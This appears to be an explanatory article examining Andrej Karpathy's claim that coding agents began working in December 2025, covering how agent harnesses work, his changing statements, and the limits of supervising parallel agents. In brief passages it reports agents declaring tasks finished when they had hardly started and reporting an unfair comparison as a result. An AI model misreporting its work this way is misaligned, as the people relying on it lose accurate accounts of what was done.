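# Andrej Karpathy's claim that coding agents transformed programming after December 2025

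## What did Andrej Karpathy say, and what is a coding agent?

In February 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and teacher, wrote on the social network X that coding agents "basically didn't work" before December 2025 and had worked since. On a podcast in March he said he had hardly typed a line of code since December. A coding agent is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that uses tools in a loop to read files, edit code and run tests until it finishes a programming task. Karpathy said that programmers, who had typed instructions in formal languages since the first computers, now explain the work in English and review the results.

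Karpathy's claim drew an audience because of his career. According to the biography on his website, he was a founding member of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and a research scientist there from 2015 to 2017. He then directed AI at Tesla until 2022, where he led the computer vision team for the Autopilot driving system, and returned to OpenAI between 2023 and 2024. As a doctoral student at Stanford, he had designed the university's first deep learning course. By early 2026 he worked independently and ran Eureka Labs, an education start-up. He had about 1.9 million followers on X, according to a Fortune article excerpted in OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI researcher's autonomous agents ran 700 experiments in 2 days*. He was not selling a coding agent at the time, though he later took a job at Anthropic, which does sell one.

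### How a coding agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. To open a file or start a program, it needs a harness, the program around the model that gives it tools, permissions and instructions. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two well-known harnesses for software work. In *What is agentic engineering?*, the programmer Simon Willison writes that agents "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and he defines a coding agent as one that can both write and execute code.

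The loop is easiest to follow with a small bug. Suppose an online shop shows ten products per page, and a customer complains that the last product never appears. The bug is in one line of code, which calculates the number of pages by dividing the number of products by ten and dropping the remainder. With 21 products, the line gives 2 pages, so nobody sees product 21. The programmer, who does not yet know the cause, asks the agent to find out why the last product is missing and fix it.

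1. The harness sends the model this request, together with a set of standing instructions that the programmer does not see, a list of the tools on offer, and a short description of the project.
2. The model does not know where the fault is, so its output is a request for a tool: search the project for the word "page". The harness picks the request out of the model's text, runs the search, and adds the result to the record of the session.
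3. The harness sends the whole record back. The model now asks for the file that contains the page calculation, and in the next round it has the contents.
4. The model proposes an edit, which is to add one to the result of the division. With 21 products that makes 3 pages. The harness writes the change into the file.
5. The model asks for a run of the project's tests, which are small programs that compare what the software does with what it should do. One test fails. With 20 products the shop should have 2 pages, and the edited line gives 3, the last of them empty.
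6. The error message goes into the record as well. On reading it, the model replaces the edit with one that rounds the division up: 21 products give 3 pages and 20 give 2. It runs the tests again, they pass, and it writes a closing message without asking for another tool. The harness then hands control back to the programmer.

Willison estimates in *How coding agents work* that a simple version of the loop takes only a few dozen lines of code. *A coding agent is six functions in a trenchcoat* builds an agent from three tools, which read a file, write a file and run a command. Commercial harnesses add many safeguards. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka explains in *Components of A Coding Agent* that, before running anything, a harness can check whether the tool exists, whether the request has the right form, whether the file is inside the project, and whether the user has to approve.

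The failed test in step 5 makes the loop useful. The model's first idea looked right but was wrong, and the test exposed the mistake without a person having to point it out. Agents are therefore much better suited to tasks that come with such a test.

The record causes trouble on long tasks. A language model keeps nothing between requests, so the harness has to send the entire record every time. Codemia's *Inside a Coding Agent* (2026) therefore treats the record as the agent's whole working state: the current files, the last test output and the attempts so far. The record grows with every file and error message, but the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, is limited. As Raschka explains, harnesses cope by shortening long outputs and summarising older events. Each cut can remove something the model will need later. The shop's bug takes about six rounds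 to fix and never gets near the limit. A job of several hundred rounds does, and the outcome then depends heavily on whether the model keeps to its plan and keeps trying after repeated test failures.

Programmers already had two simpler ways of using language models. One is autocomplete, where the programmer starts a line and the model offers the rest. Karpathy still worked mostly like this in October 2025. In an interview excerpted in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, he said that he wrote a lot from scratch, let the model complete the piece he had begun, and found the completion correct most of the time. The other is chat, where the programmer describes the code in a chatbot's window and copies the answer into the editor. The first-hand account in Pinecoder's *My old job feels very distant now* (2026) covers both. Tab completion could pick up patterns that were already on the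 page and do little else; for real suggestions the author pasted code out of ChatGPT, ran it, and tinkered with the result. (The author remembers this fondly, as a way of learning an unfamiliar field while building something in it.)

Autocomplete would help with the shop's bug only once the programmer had found the faulty line. Chat would probably fix the line if the programmer pasted in the right part of the program, but the mistake of adding one would be found only if the programmer ran the tests and pasted the error message back into the chat. In a chat, the person does the job of the harness. In *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, the developer Michael Lynch (2026) recalls that, after a period of copying back and forth, he was mesmerised when he first saw an agent edit files and correct its own errors.

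That was in February 2025, ten months before the change Karpathy described. Agents of this kind already existed and could sometimes do this sort of work. Lynch was delighted for a few days, but the agent froze and often reported a task as finished when it had hardly started.

Lynch and Raschka differ on how much of the later improvement came from the models and how much from the harnesses. In October 2026, Lynch thought that the models accounted for most of the improvement and that the software around them was still bad. Raschka thinks the harness can be what makes one model work better than another. He also suspects, though he calls this speculation, that a good open model in the right harness would match the leading commercial products. Karpathy credited the models in his post.

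### The post of 25 February 2026

Karpathy wrote that it was hard to convey how much programming had changed in two months. He said the change had come "specifically this last December" rather than through the usual gradual progress. Most reports picked up his claim, which Willison (2026) copied out the next day, that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He wrote that the models now had "significantly higher quality, long-term coherence and tenacity" and could "power through large and long tasks", which he called extremely disruptive to the way programmers normally work.

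Each of the three qualities relates to part of the loop. Quality concerns the single edit, which a better model is more likely to get right at the first attempt. Coherence over a long stretch means that a late step still agrees with an early decision, even after the harness has condensed the record. Tenacity means that an agent responds to a failure by trying another approach instead of stopping or announcing success. gu-log's *Programming is Becoming Unrecognizable*, a commentary on the post, illustrates the older failure with a twenty-step task in which the agent does well through step 15, drifts at step 16, and spoils the rest. The numbers are illustrative, not measured, but they help explain why a modest gain in reliability per step could feel large to somebody handing over long jobs. If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time and never recovers from an error, it completes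 a twenty-step task about 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it completes the task about 82 percent of the time.

Karpathy concluded from this that programming was becoming unrecognisable. He said people now started up agents, gave them tasks in English, and managed and reviewed several of them at a time, instead of typing code into an editor as they had since the invention of computers ("that era is over"). NewsX quotes him as saying that this was "nowhere near 'business as usual' time in software".

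gu-log admires the post for having "zero qualifiers", which is a misreading. The famous sentence opens with the remark that "there are a number of asterisks", marks itself as opinion, and uses the word "basically" twice. Further on Karpathy filled in some of the asterisks. Agents still needed "high-level direction, judgement, taste, oversight, iteration, and hints and ideas", according to the report in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, and they did best on well-specified tasks with results that somebody can test. To a reader who asked how beginners would fare he replied that people go faster if they understand what the AI is doing for them: "It's not magic, it's delegation."

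With its caveats included, Karpathy's claim is much narrower than the headlines. It covers tasks that have a clear specification and a check at the end, directed by someone who knows what to ask for. He also softened his claim that agents did not work before December. In a later interview at Sequoia Ascent, an event of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he described those earlier agents as "kind of helpful", according to Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*. The *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* from Karpathy's blog, which an AI model wrote for him, describes the agents of 2025 as useful but in need of frequent correction. That is closer to what Lynch saw in February 2025 than the original claim is.

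Karpathy published the post at about 18:50 UTC on 25 February, mid-morning in California, according to the timestamp that X builds into the number at the end of a post's address. gu-log also puts the original on the morning of the 25th, while Willison's copy is dated 26 February. Some accounts date the post to early March, probably because of reports like the one that NewsX, an Indian news channel, ran on 7 March. That report called the post recent without giving its date and set it beside two newer ones. The first, from 5 March, was about nanochat, Karpathy's project for training small language models cheaply. The second, from 6 March, begins "this is what post-agi feels like" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities).

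### The camera dashboard

Karpathy supported the claim with one example from the weekend before. He wanted a page that showed how a vision model interpreted the video from his home cameras. He wrote a single two-sentence prompt, which gu-log reproduces.

The prompt starts with the network address, user name and password of a computer in his house, a DGX Spark. Baisya (2025), in *Day One with DGX Spark*, describes this as a small desktop machine that the chip maker Nvidia launched in October 2025, with 128 gigabytes of memory that its processor and graphics chip share. The agent was to log in and set up SSH keys. SSH is the standard way to control one computer from another, and a key is a file that takes the place of the password at later logins. (Nvidia has a tool that does the same after a first login by password, according to the notes in *Setting up a Spark DGX* (2025).)

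Karpathy then asked the agent to install vLLM, a free program that makes a language model available to other programs, and to download Qwen3-VL, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that answers questions about pictures and video. He asked it to "bench" the model, meaning measure how it performed on this machine. The agent then had to set up an endpoint, an address where another program can send a video and get the model's answer, and build a basic web page for the dashboard. It had to test all of this and register it with systemd, the part of Linux that starts programs when the computer starts and restarts them after a crash. Finally, it had to write a report for Karpathy and notes for itself, which a later session could read even though the agent's own model would remember nothing.

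The agent worked for about 30 minutes. It ran into several problems, searched the web for solutions, tried them, and came back with the report. "It was all hands-free", Karpathy wrote. He judged that the job would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

Parts of the job were difficult and time-consuming. The DGX Spark combines Nvidia's graphics software with an ARM processor, a type more common in phones than in machines for AI work, and much of the usual software did not yet support that combination. When Willison reviewed the machine, he got one version of PyTorch, the standard library for neural networks, to run on it but failed with the next, and he found the process confusing. An agent that gets through such problems by searching, trying things and reading error messages shows the kind of tenacity Karpathy meant.

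In other respects it was close to an ideal case. The project was new, so the agent had no old code to understand or break. The project's only user was the person giving the instructions, and he could tolerate an ugly page or a crash. Nearly every request in the prompt had a result that could be checked, such as whether the login worked, the server answered or the page loaded. Willison has described coding agents as brute-force tools that do well once someone has reduced a problem to a clear goal and given them the means to work towards it, which is a fair description of what this prompt did. The main parts were public software with public instructions, so the work was mostly putting them together.

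The prompt also contains more expertise than its length suggests. Karpathy names the serving program, the vision model and the service manager, and puts them in a sensible order. Someone who had never run a model at home would not have known to ask for vLLM or systemd. When a developer asked under the post whether a few "chosen prompters" would replace teams of hundreds, Karpathy answered that deep technical expertise "may be even more of a multiplier than before". The example is only one job, and we have only his word for both the half hour and the weekend. It shows that an agent could do this in February 2026, but not that an agent would have failed in November, because he reports no attempt from then.

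### The podcast of 20 March 2026

Karpathy made a stronger claim about his own coding three and a half weeks later, in a conversation with the investor Sarah Guo published as No Priors' *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI* (2026). He said that until December he had written about 80 percent of his code himself and left 20 percent to agents, and that the proportions then reversed. By March he thought the agents' share was even larger. Fortune's report the next day, *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026), quotes the most widely repeated sentence from the conversation: "I don't think I've typed like a line of code probably since December".

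The sentence is slightly at odds with what he wrote in January, much closer to the events. In the notes covered by The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*, he said his coding was 80 percent manual in November and 80 percent done by agents in December, with the remaining 20 percent going to his own edits and touch-ups, so he was still typing some lines. Most likely, the manual share kept shrinking after December and he rounded it down to nothing in conversation, where he also said "probably". Both accounts describe a reversal within a few weeks.

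He then turned to other software engineers, saying that anyone who found a random one at a desk would see that "their default workflow of building software is completely different as of December". The quotation is from the Versolexis transcript, and Ma's paraphrase in Fortune has the same meaning.

The transcripts should be read with some caution because they were made by software that got some names wrong. In the Versolexis version, Karpathy speaks of running sessions of "Claude Code or Cursor" and describes the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger in front of a screen full of Cursor agents. A second transcription, in The AI Corner's *Andrej Karpathy*, has "Codex" instead of "Cursor", and a third, *The Agent Revolution* (2026), has "Codecs", which may well be a machine's misspelling of Codex. So he almost certainly meant OpenAI's Codex rather than Cursor, a code editor from another company.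 The AI Corner's version also wrongly places the December in question in 2024. The statements about his typing and about the random engineer do not depend on any of these words.

### Four claims in one

The post and the podcast together contain four claims. Each needs its own kind of evidence, and one could be true while another is false.

1. Coding agents crossed a threshold, from not working to working. A steady improvement can feel like a threshold to one user, at the moment when handing over a task starts to cost less effort than doing it. To tell a jump from a slope takes measurements of many models over a long period, and some agreement on what "working" means.

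2. It happened in December 2025. The Decoder connects Karpathy's change of mind with two releases of that winter, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2; as late as October he had called the excitement about agents exaggerated. But the month in which a person notices a change and the month in which it occurs need not be the same, particularly when the month contains a holiday and some free time to experiment.

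3. Karpathy's own work changed. For this he is the best witness there is, and his accounts from January, February and March point the same way. They are less reliable on exact proportions, and he was an unusual programmer to begin with: an expert without an employer, mostly working on projects of his own choosing.

4. The default way of working changed across the whole profession. Here his testimony counts for least, since he could not see the random engineer's desk. Guo replied with a story about a team that her firm, Conviction, works with, where no engineer writes code by hand and all of them wear microphones and whisper to their agents. It is a vivid detail about one team, in the circle of a Silicon Valley investor, and millions of programmers work in banks, hospitals and government offices, on software older than some of their colleagues.

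## What did he think of coding agents before December 2025?

In October 2025 Karpathy was using coding agents every day, but they had been no help on a project he had just finished. He discussed both in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Patel published on 17 October as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Fortune (2025) reported that his "sobering assessment" had sent shockwaves through the tech world. When he changed his view in January, The Decoder contrasted his new notes with his statement in the interview that "they just don't work" and called the change a complete reversal.

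Patel had asked why Karpathy expected a "decade of agents" rather than a "year of agents", a slogan in the industry at the time. Karpathy answered that people were over-predicting. He thought of an agent as something like an employee or an intern, and asked Patel to imagine giving one the work of the podcast's staff. He said nobody did this because agents did not work. They lacked intelligence, could not operate a computer the way a person does, and did not learn on the job. He thought fixing all this would take about ten years. He based the estimate on 15 years of watching predictions in the field go wrong, and admitted that "it just feels like a decade to me".

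That is a far stricter standard than fixing a bug. An agent could fix the page count in the online shop from the previous section and still be useless as an intern, because it starts each session with only the notes somebody has left in its files. An intern who hears on Monday that the shop never shows an empty last page will still know it on Thursday, and will probably apply it to the search results too.

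Within a day, Willison (2025) pointed out the difference in a link post also titled *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He agreed that agents able to replace a person would not arrive in 2025, but wrote that coding agents that run tools in a loop were "here already". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought a decade was absurdly long, and in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* he guessed that Karpathy would only count something as an agent if it was close to AGI. In a follow-up that Mowshowitz quotes, Karpathy described his forecasts as five to ten times more pessimistic than the talk at a San Francisco AI party, but still optimistic compared with those of sceptics.

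So the famous four words are weak evidence of how well an agent could edit code that October. In his previous answer, Karpathy had called the early agents, including Claude and Codex, "extremely impressive". His comments later in the interview about his own code are much better evidence, and they were not flattering to the agents.

### The trouble with nanochat

Nanochat is a small codebase for building a chatbot like ChatGPT, covering every step from training a language model to talking with it in a chat window. According to Gizmodo, it lets anyone build such a model in a matter of hours for as little as $100. Karpathy spent a little over a month on its 8,000 or so lines and released it on 13 October, a day or two before he talked to Patel. When somebody asked how much of it he had written by hand, he replied that it was "basically entirely hand-written (with tab autocomplete)". He had tried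 Claude and Codex agents a few times, but they "just didn't work well enough at all ...", he wrote in a reply that a reader copied to Hacker News.

He gave Patel one example in detail. Nanochat trains its model on eight graphics chips at once. Each chip has a copy of the model, reads a different batch of text, and computes gradients, which are proposed changes to the model's numbers that would help it predict that text better. The chips have to pool their gradients after every batch, or the eight copies would become different. Programmers usually leave this to Distributed Data Parallel (DDP), a ready-made wrapper in PyTorch that pools the gradients automatically while the chips are still computing them. Karpathy did not need DDP because he had written his own pooling routine and put it in the optimizer, the part of the program that applies the changes.

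The agents kept trying to get him to use DDP instead of his own design. Both work, but DDP is common in public code, and his design was specific to this project. He said the models mistook what he was writing for normal code.

Similarly, he complained that the agents wrapped his code in error handling, as if it were a commercial product that must never crash, when he had deliberately made some simple assumptions and was happy for the program to stop if they failed. They also called outdated functions and made the code longer and more complicated. He could clean up after them, but then he had gained nothing, which is what he meant by "not net useful". He also found it tedious to describe a change in English when he could go to the right line and let autocomplete finish it with less typing.

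Some of this is because Karpathy wrote nanochat for teaching. He advised students to keep it open on one monitor while they rebuilt it on the other without copying and pasting. A needless safeguard is a fault in teaching code because students have to read it and wonder why it is there, though the same safeguard might be welcome in a bank's payment system.

He explained that the project might be "too far off the data distribution", meaning too unlike the code the models had learned from. Patel pushed back a little, asking why a model couldn't add the techniques in nanochat when most are in published papers and some are in public code. "They know, but they don't fully know", Karpathy said. A model could describe a technique and still fail to fit it into a program with its own style and assumptions. Patel noted that forecasts of runaway AI progress depend on AI doing AI research, so if agents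 were worst at this sort of code, that progress would come later. Karpathy agreed, and said this was one reason his own forecasts were longer.

Readers disagreed about how unusual the project was. One on Hacker News joked that Karpathy's explanation showed why the models had always been useless to him, since everything he did must be too far off the distribution. Mowshowitz presumed that Karpathy's problems were unusually hard for AI and his bar for acceptable code very high, but he recognised the fault from his own use. He wrote that it is reasonable for a model to assume DDP, but that the user should be able to correct the assumption without the model returning to it.

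Karpathy did let models write parts of nanochat. They were very good at boilerplate, the routine code that is much the same in thousands of programs, and he had them write some of the code for the project's report, where a mistake would do little harm. They also helped with the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a language model reads. He wanted a faster version in Rust, a language he was fairly new to, and he felt safe letting the model write some of it because he had tests and a Python version he understood completely. When he had 20 minutes to spare, he would paste the entire project into "the oracle", his name for GPT-5 Pro, then OpenAI's strongest model, and ask it questions.

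In October, Karpathy had said there was "a bit of vibe coding" in the tokenizer. (Vibe coding is his term for telling a model what you want and accepting the code without reading it closely.) In his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, published on 19 December 2025, he wrote that he had vibe coded the same tokenizer, and gave it as an example of what professionals could now do. By December he had become more inclined to give the model credit for the code.

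### From October to January

The year review makes the supposed reversal in December harder to date. Karpathy called Claude Code the first convincing demonstration of an agent, and wrote that 2025 was the year in which AI "crossed a capability threshold", after which people could build impressive programs just by describing them in English. He did not single out December, though more than half of the month had passed when he wrote the review. The only turning point he named was the release of OpenAI's o3 model early in the year, when, in his view, anyone could feel the difference a new training method had made. He also cited the Patel interview and said he still believed both that progress would be fast and that a lot of work remained.

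A week later, on 26 December, he wrote the post that *Andrej Karpathy on the Evolving Programmer Landscape* (2025) reproduces. The post opens "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer", and it had 16 million views when that copy was made. He felt he could be ten times more powerful if he could "string together what has become available over the last ~year". Failing to do so felt "decidedly like skill issue", gamers' slang for blaming the player and not the game. He then listed many things to master, including subagents, permissions, plugins and hooks, nearly all of which belong to the harness and not to the model. He compared the situation to a "powerful alien tool" being handed around without a manual.

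Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, replied that he felt this way most weeks and still sometimes started on a problem by hand before remembering that Claude could probably do it. Karpathy answered by comparing the tool to a weapon that shot pellets or misfired, but once in a while, if you held it just right, fired a laser beam that melted your problem.

A month after that, on 26 January 2026, he published the notes reporting his switch from 80 percent manual coding in November to 80 percent agent coding in December. According to the summary in *LLM Coding Notes* (2026), he called this the biggest change to his basic workflow in about 20 years of programming. He said agents, "Claude & Codex especially", had "crossed some kind of threshold of coherence around December 2025". He also listed many things the agents still did badly and advised watching them closely on any code that matters.

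The figures are round, and he did not say whether they are percentages of lines of code, hours, tasks or something else, which could differ widely. His 80 percent for November also included autocomplete, so a model was already finishing many of his lines. In the switch to agents, he gave up choosing the place in the file and starting the line himself. In January he also guessed that something similar was happening to a low double-digit percentage of engineers, a much more modest claim than the one he made about a random engineer on the podcast in March.

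### Did he contradict himself?

The podcast host Rob Wiblin says Karpathy completely reversed his view in two months, from calling agents "slop" to calling them alien tools that were rocking the profession. Karpathy did use the word "slop", but he used it to criticize an industry that he thought was pretending the results were amazing. A few sentences later, he said the models were amazing and still needed a lot of work.

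Part of the apparent reversal comes from a change of standard. In October he was comparing agents with an employee, and in January with writing the code himself. He still described them in January as something like a hasty junior developer who needed watching. He did not claim in the January notes that an agent could now hold a job or learn from one week to the next, so his forecast of a decade could stand.

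The code he was writing had changed as well. He had spent the early autumn on nanochat, where the code had to be arranged precisely. In his April 2026 talk at Sequoia, Karpathy recalled that in December he was "on a break" and had more time, that the pieces of code "just came out fine", and that he kept asking for bigger ones until he couldn't remember when he had last corrected one. This led him to what he called "infinity side projects". Agents do best on new programs for one's own use, since there is no old code with odd assumptions and no colleague who might object. Addy Osmani likewise wrote in *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding* that the flip from 80/20 to 20/80 may apply more to new or personal projects than to existing ones. Even if the tools had stayed the same, moving from nanochat to side projects would very likely have raised Karpathy's share of agent-written code, though perhaps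 not to 80 percent.

The December post is the hardest to reconcile with a sudden jump that month. It describes tools that had accumulated over a year and a user who had not yet learned to combine them, rather than tools that had started working a few weeks earlier. It also conflicts with his later memories, because someone who cannot recall his last correction would not usually describe his tool as firing pellets. The change may have come very late in the month, during the break. Or he may already have been leaving most of his code to agents on 26 December, but felt behind because he could see how much more other people were getting out of them.

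In *A Year Of Vibes*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2025) recalls announcing in June that he now used Claude Code "almost entirely hands-off", four months before Karpathy told Patel that autocomplete was his "sweet spot". The agents of mid-2025 were therefore good enough to do most of the work for at least one experienced programmer, and some of what Karpathy noticed in December must have been him catching up with what agents could already do. He probably wouldn't object to this, since on No Priors in March he was still calling his failures with agents a skill issue.

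Skill doesn't explain everything. Karpathy could explain to a model how nanochat pools its gradients about as well as anyone, yet he said the models couldn't handle it. In his January notes, he credited the tools. In the copy on the developer site Peerlist, the sentence with the 80/20 figures begins "Given the latest lift in LLM coding capability".

Karpathy never reported giving the old and new agents the same task in the same code, which would be the best test, but he did go back to nanochat. gu-log's *Karpathy's Honest Take* (10 February 2026) covers his two attempts to have agents improve the project by running experiments on their own, both of which "basically didn't work". According to gu-log, the agents still had trouble where the code was unusual on purpose, the same problem as with DDP. Yet he now found them "incredibly net useful" for clear, limited tasks with a person checking,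 whereas in October he had not found them useful on balance for the same project. Some of that difference may be due to four months of practice in choosing what to ask for, but it is the strongest sign in his own account that the agents had improved too.

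## How did he work with agents in March 2026?

By March 2026, Karpathy was giving agents whole features to build and had mostly stopped thinking in lines or functions. On No Priors he called these larger units of work "macro-actions". He described the method in a few minutes. When Sarah Guo asked what limited him, he answered that you want to be Peter Steinberger, the programmer with a screen full of Codex agents, and continued in the second person. He never said how many agents he usually ran himself or on which projects, so it is hard to tell how much of this he did daily and how much he was still working towards.

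### One feature per agent

The programmer first splits the work among several agents. One builds a new feature, and a second builds another feature "that's not gonna interfere with the other one", as Karpathy put it in the No Priors transcript. A third does research, and a fourth plans something to build later. The programmer then reviews their work, "depending on how much you care about that code".

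Finding tasks that don't interfere with each other takes some thought. Suppose the online shop with the missing product now needs wish lists, a monthly sales report, and prices in euros as well as dollars. One agent can build the wish lists while another builds the report, because the two share hardly any code. The currency change, however, affects every price in the program. If a third agent works on it at the same time, it may edit the same files as the agent writing the report. Or the two changes may combine without an error message, and the report will add euros to dollars. Teaching slides from UT Austin recommend drawing which tasks depend on which, starting only those that don't depend on unfinished work, and making decisions that affect several tasks one at a time, so the programmer would make the currency change first.

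Research is easier to delegate because the agent doesn't need to change the program. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, Willison recommends a trick from the programmer Josh Bleecher Snyder, who calls it sending out a scout. A programmer gives an agent a difficult task in a large program, with no intention of keeping its code, to see which files it changes and where it gets stuck.

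Karpathy's rule for review was much the same as in his January notes, although in those notes, quoted in *claude code 4 from the before times*, he also called the excitement about swarms of agents "too much for right now". The rule is easy to apply to a home dashboard or the shop's payment code, but it helps less with the sales report, where a mistake could go unnoticed until someone does the taxes.

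In the same notes, Karpathy advised giving an agent success criteria instead of step-by-step orders, and having it write the tests first and then make them pass. A programmer who has checked the tests then has less to review in the code.

### Separate copies, instructions and memory

Agents that work at the same time usually need separate copies of the program. A repository holds a program's files and the history of their changes, and a checkout is a working copy of it. If two agents share a checkout, one may overwrite the other's edits or run its tests on half-finished code. According to Software Mansion's *going 10x*, full copies are simple, but each needs its own setup and has to be kept up to date with the others. A shared folder works only if the tasks are clearly separate, and even then no agent should run a tool that rewrites files the others are using.

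Karpathy said that Steinberger had ten repositories checked out and moved between them, which may be slightly simplified. In October 2025, Steinberger described running three to eight agents in a three-by-three grid of terminal windows, most of them in the same folder (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Just Talk To It*). Steinberger may have changed his habits by March, or Karpathy may have been going by the photograph he mentioned.

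Separate copies also only postpone some conflicts, because somebody still has to combine the results. In an early prototype at Anthropic, each agent claimed a task by writing a small file so that the others would pick a different one. Their changes still conflicted often, though the model could usually resolve them.

Each agent also needs to know the local rules. Programmers put these in an instruction file, usually AGENTS.md (or CLAUDE.md for Claude Code), which the harness gives the model at the start of a session. The shop's file might include instructions for running the tests and a rule against changing the payment code. A memory tool saves notes on things learned in one session for use in the next. Karpathy thought most coding agents had weak memory and did little more than summarise the session when the context window was full.

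karashiiro, a pseudonymous developer of coding agents who had criticised Karpathy's December post, illustrates the weakness with an invented agent that finds its own old notes. They record that it created a package of tests and "validated" it. They do not record which testing tool it used or what the validation consisted of, so it has to work all that out again.

Agents can also fail to follow good instructions. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* is a first-hand account by a researcher who spent at least 15 hours a day with them, mostly using Claude Code and the Opus 4.5 model. Before each new part of the program, the researcher wrote a careful instruction file that included a list of things not to do. The agents often did not read it or soon lost track of it, so the researcher had to repeat the relevant lines in the chat.

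The last part of the setup was a second subscription. Coding agents are usually sold for a monthly fee with a usage limit, and Karpathy said that when he reached his limit on Codex, he should switch to Claude. He had been trying this "a little bit". The second product doesn't have the session history from the first, so switching works much better if plans and instructions are in ordinary files that both can read. *Agentmaxxing* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a more ambitious version from April, in which the developer runs several companies' agents at once and coordinates them personally.

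### How many agents can one person supervise?

Karpathy said Steinberger's agents took about 20 minutes per task if they were prompted correctly and set to high effort. That figure and the ten checkouts are enough to estimate how much attention each task gets, though Karpathy gave only the figures and not the estimate.

If a person spends *r* minutes on each task, reading the result and writing the next instruction, and the agent then runs for 20 minutes, each checkout needs attention once every 20 + *r* minutes. One person can therefore keep (20 + *r*)/*r* checkouts going. For ten checkouts, *r* is about 2.2 minutes.

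| Minutes of attention per task | Checkouts one person can keep busy | Tasks finished per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 60 |
| 2.2 | 10 | 27 |
| 5 | 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 3 | 6 |

In 2.2 minutes a person can see that the tests passed, try the new page, and type another request, but can't read the code for a whole feature. Someone who wants to spend five minutes on each result can supervise at most five agents, and fewer in practice, because the formula leaves no time for breaks, failed runs, or recalling the previous task.

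Adding agents does not help once the person is fully occupied. At five minutes per task, one person gets through 12 tasks an hour, whether there are five checkouts or fifty. With ten checkouts, a full round takes 50 minutes, and each agent works for 20 minutes and waits for 30. Longer runs allow more time per task (6.7 minutes if each of the ten agents runs for an hour), but an hour of work will usually produce more to read. To finish more, the person has to spend less time on each task, either by having good tests do some of the checking or by skipping some of it.

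Others had reached the same conclusion from experience. Willison wrote in October 2025 that he was sceptical of parallel agents at first because his own reviewing speed was the "natural bottleneck". Tibo, a member of OpenAI's Codex team, said early in 2026 that the limit was now how fast people could help and supervise. *Agentic Coding Ascension Notes* calls it "simply infeasible" for a human to keep up with how fast agents produce code.

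The 20-minute run time may also be optimistic. In *git worktrees with parallel agents in practice*, richstone found that most tasks were too short to make parallel agents worthwhile, and that switching between agents every five minutes was exhausting. Only very repetitive jobs, such as applying the same procedure to 30 files, ran for 20 to 30 minutes. If runs last five minutes and each result gets 2.2 minutes of attention, one person can keep about three agents busy.

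Some people accept the limit willingly. Fred Hutch's *Bipartite* (2026) describes a scientist's own workflow, which also uses several full copies of a repository. The scientist personally decides which of the problems that agents discover are worth pursuing, has to step in "a good fraction of the time", and wants to keep that part of the job. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, Steinberger himself later put less weight on the juggling and more on better harnesses and loops that need less attention.

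### Token throughput

Karpathy responded to the bottleneck by involving himself less in the work. He wanted to maximize "token throughput", the number of tokens his agents processed. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, and companies measure what a model reads and writes in tokens. "I feel nervous when I have subscription left over", he told Guo. He compared this to his time as a PhD student, when an idle graphics chip made him nervous because it could have been running an experiment.

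Guo said that whenever she was waiting for an agent, her instinct was to start another task, and that this was stressful because it made her the bottleneck. Karpathy agreed, and later said that a person should put in very few tokens, once in a while, and have a huge amount happen as a result. His most thorough attempt at this was AutoResearch, in which an agent ran experiments overnight without him.

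Token throughput is useful as a reminder that the subscription is already paid for and that trying an idea costs little. It is flawed as a target because it measures effort rather than results. An agent that spends an hour on the wrong approach uses as many tokens as one that builds the wish lists, and Karpathy complained in the same interview that he and his agents still got into "loops that are totally wrong".

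Karpathy had seen an expensive version of this in late February. *Karpathy's multi-agent research org experiment*, by Rhodes, describes how he set four Claude and four Codex agents to work on nanochat, each with its own graphics chip. Their task was to find out whether they could remove a cap on the model's output scores without making the model worse. Running eight agents at once was no problem, but they skipped basic comparisons. One reported that a larger network made better predictions, and Karpathy had to explain that the comparison was unfair, because larger networks nearly always predict better and also take longer to train. The chips were fully used, but the agents produced fewer useful results than the throughput would suggest.

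Karpathy also used models for work other than coding. On 2 April, he wrote on X that a large share of his tokens now went into "manipulating knowledge" (Karpathy, 2026). He collected articles and papers on a subject, and a model turned them into a private wiki of linked pages. One wiki had grown to about 100 articles and 400,000 words, and he rarely edited it himself.

### "Everything is skill issue"

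When something failed, Karpathy still suspected himself first, as he had in his December post. He told Guo that either the instructions or the memory tool was not good enough. By April he was calling "agent proficiency" a core skill of the 21st century.

This is a sensible working habit, because people who blame themselves will rewrite the request and try again, and the second attempt often works. The researcher with the 15-hour days found that the agents produced poor designs on their own but could carry out a better one efficiently after a few high-level hints.

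It is much less useful as an argument that agents work. If every failure is the user's fault, no result can be evidence against agents. Karpathy could have used the same reasoning in October 2025, when agents kept trying to use DDP in nanochat, but he blamed the models then. A fair test would have to set in advance how many attempts a competent user is allowed.

People also disagree about how much skill there is to learn. Karpathy called the possibilities infinite, because another layer of agents and instructions could always be added on top. karashiiro thinks coding agents are "easy, actually", and that users can ignore most of the features on Karpathy's December list. In karashiiro's view, nearly all of those features are ways to put information into the context window, and agents fail mainly because nobody gave them the right information at the start. Users would still bear much of the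 blame, but providing the right information is far more manageable than mastering an infinite subject.

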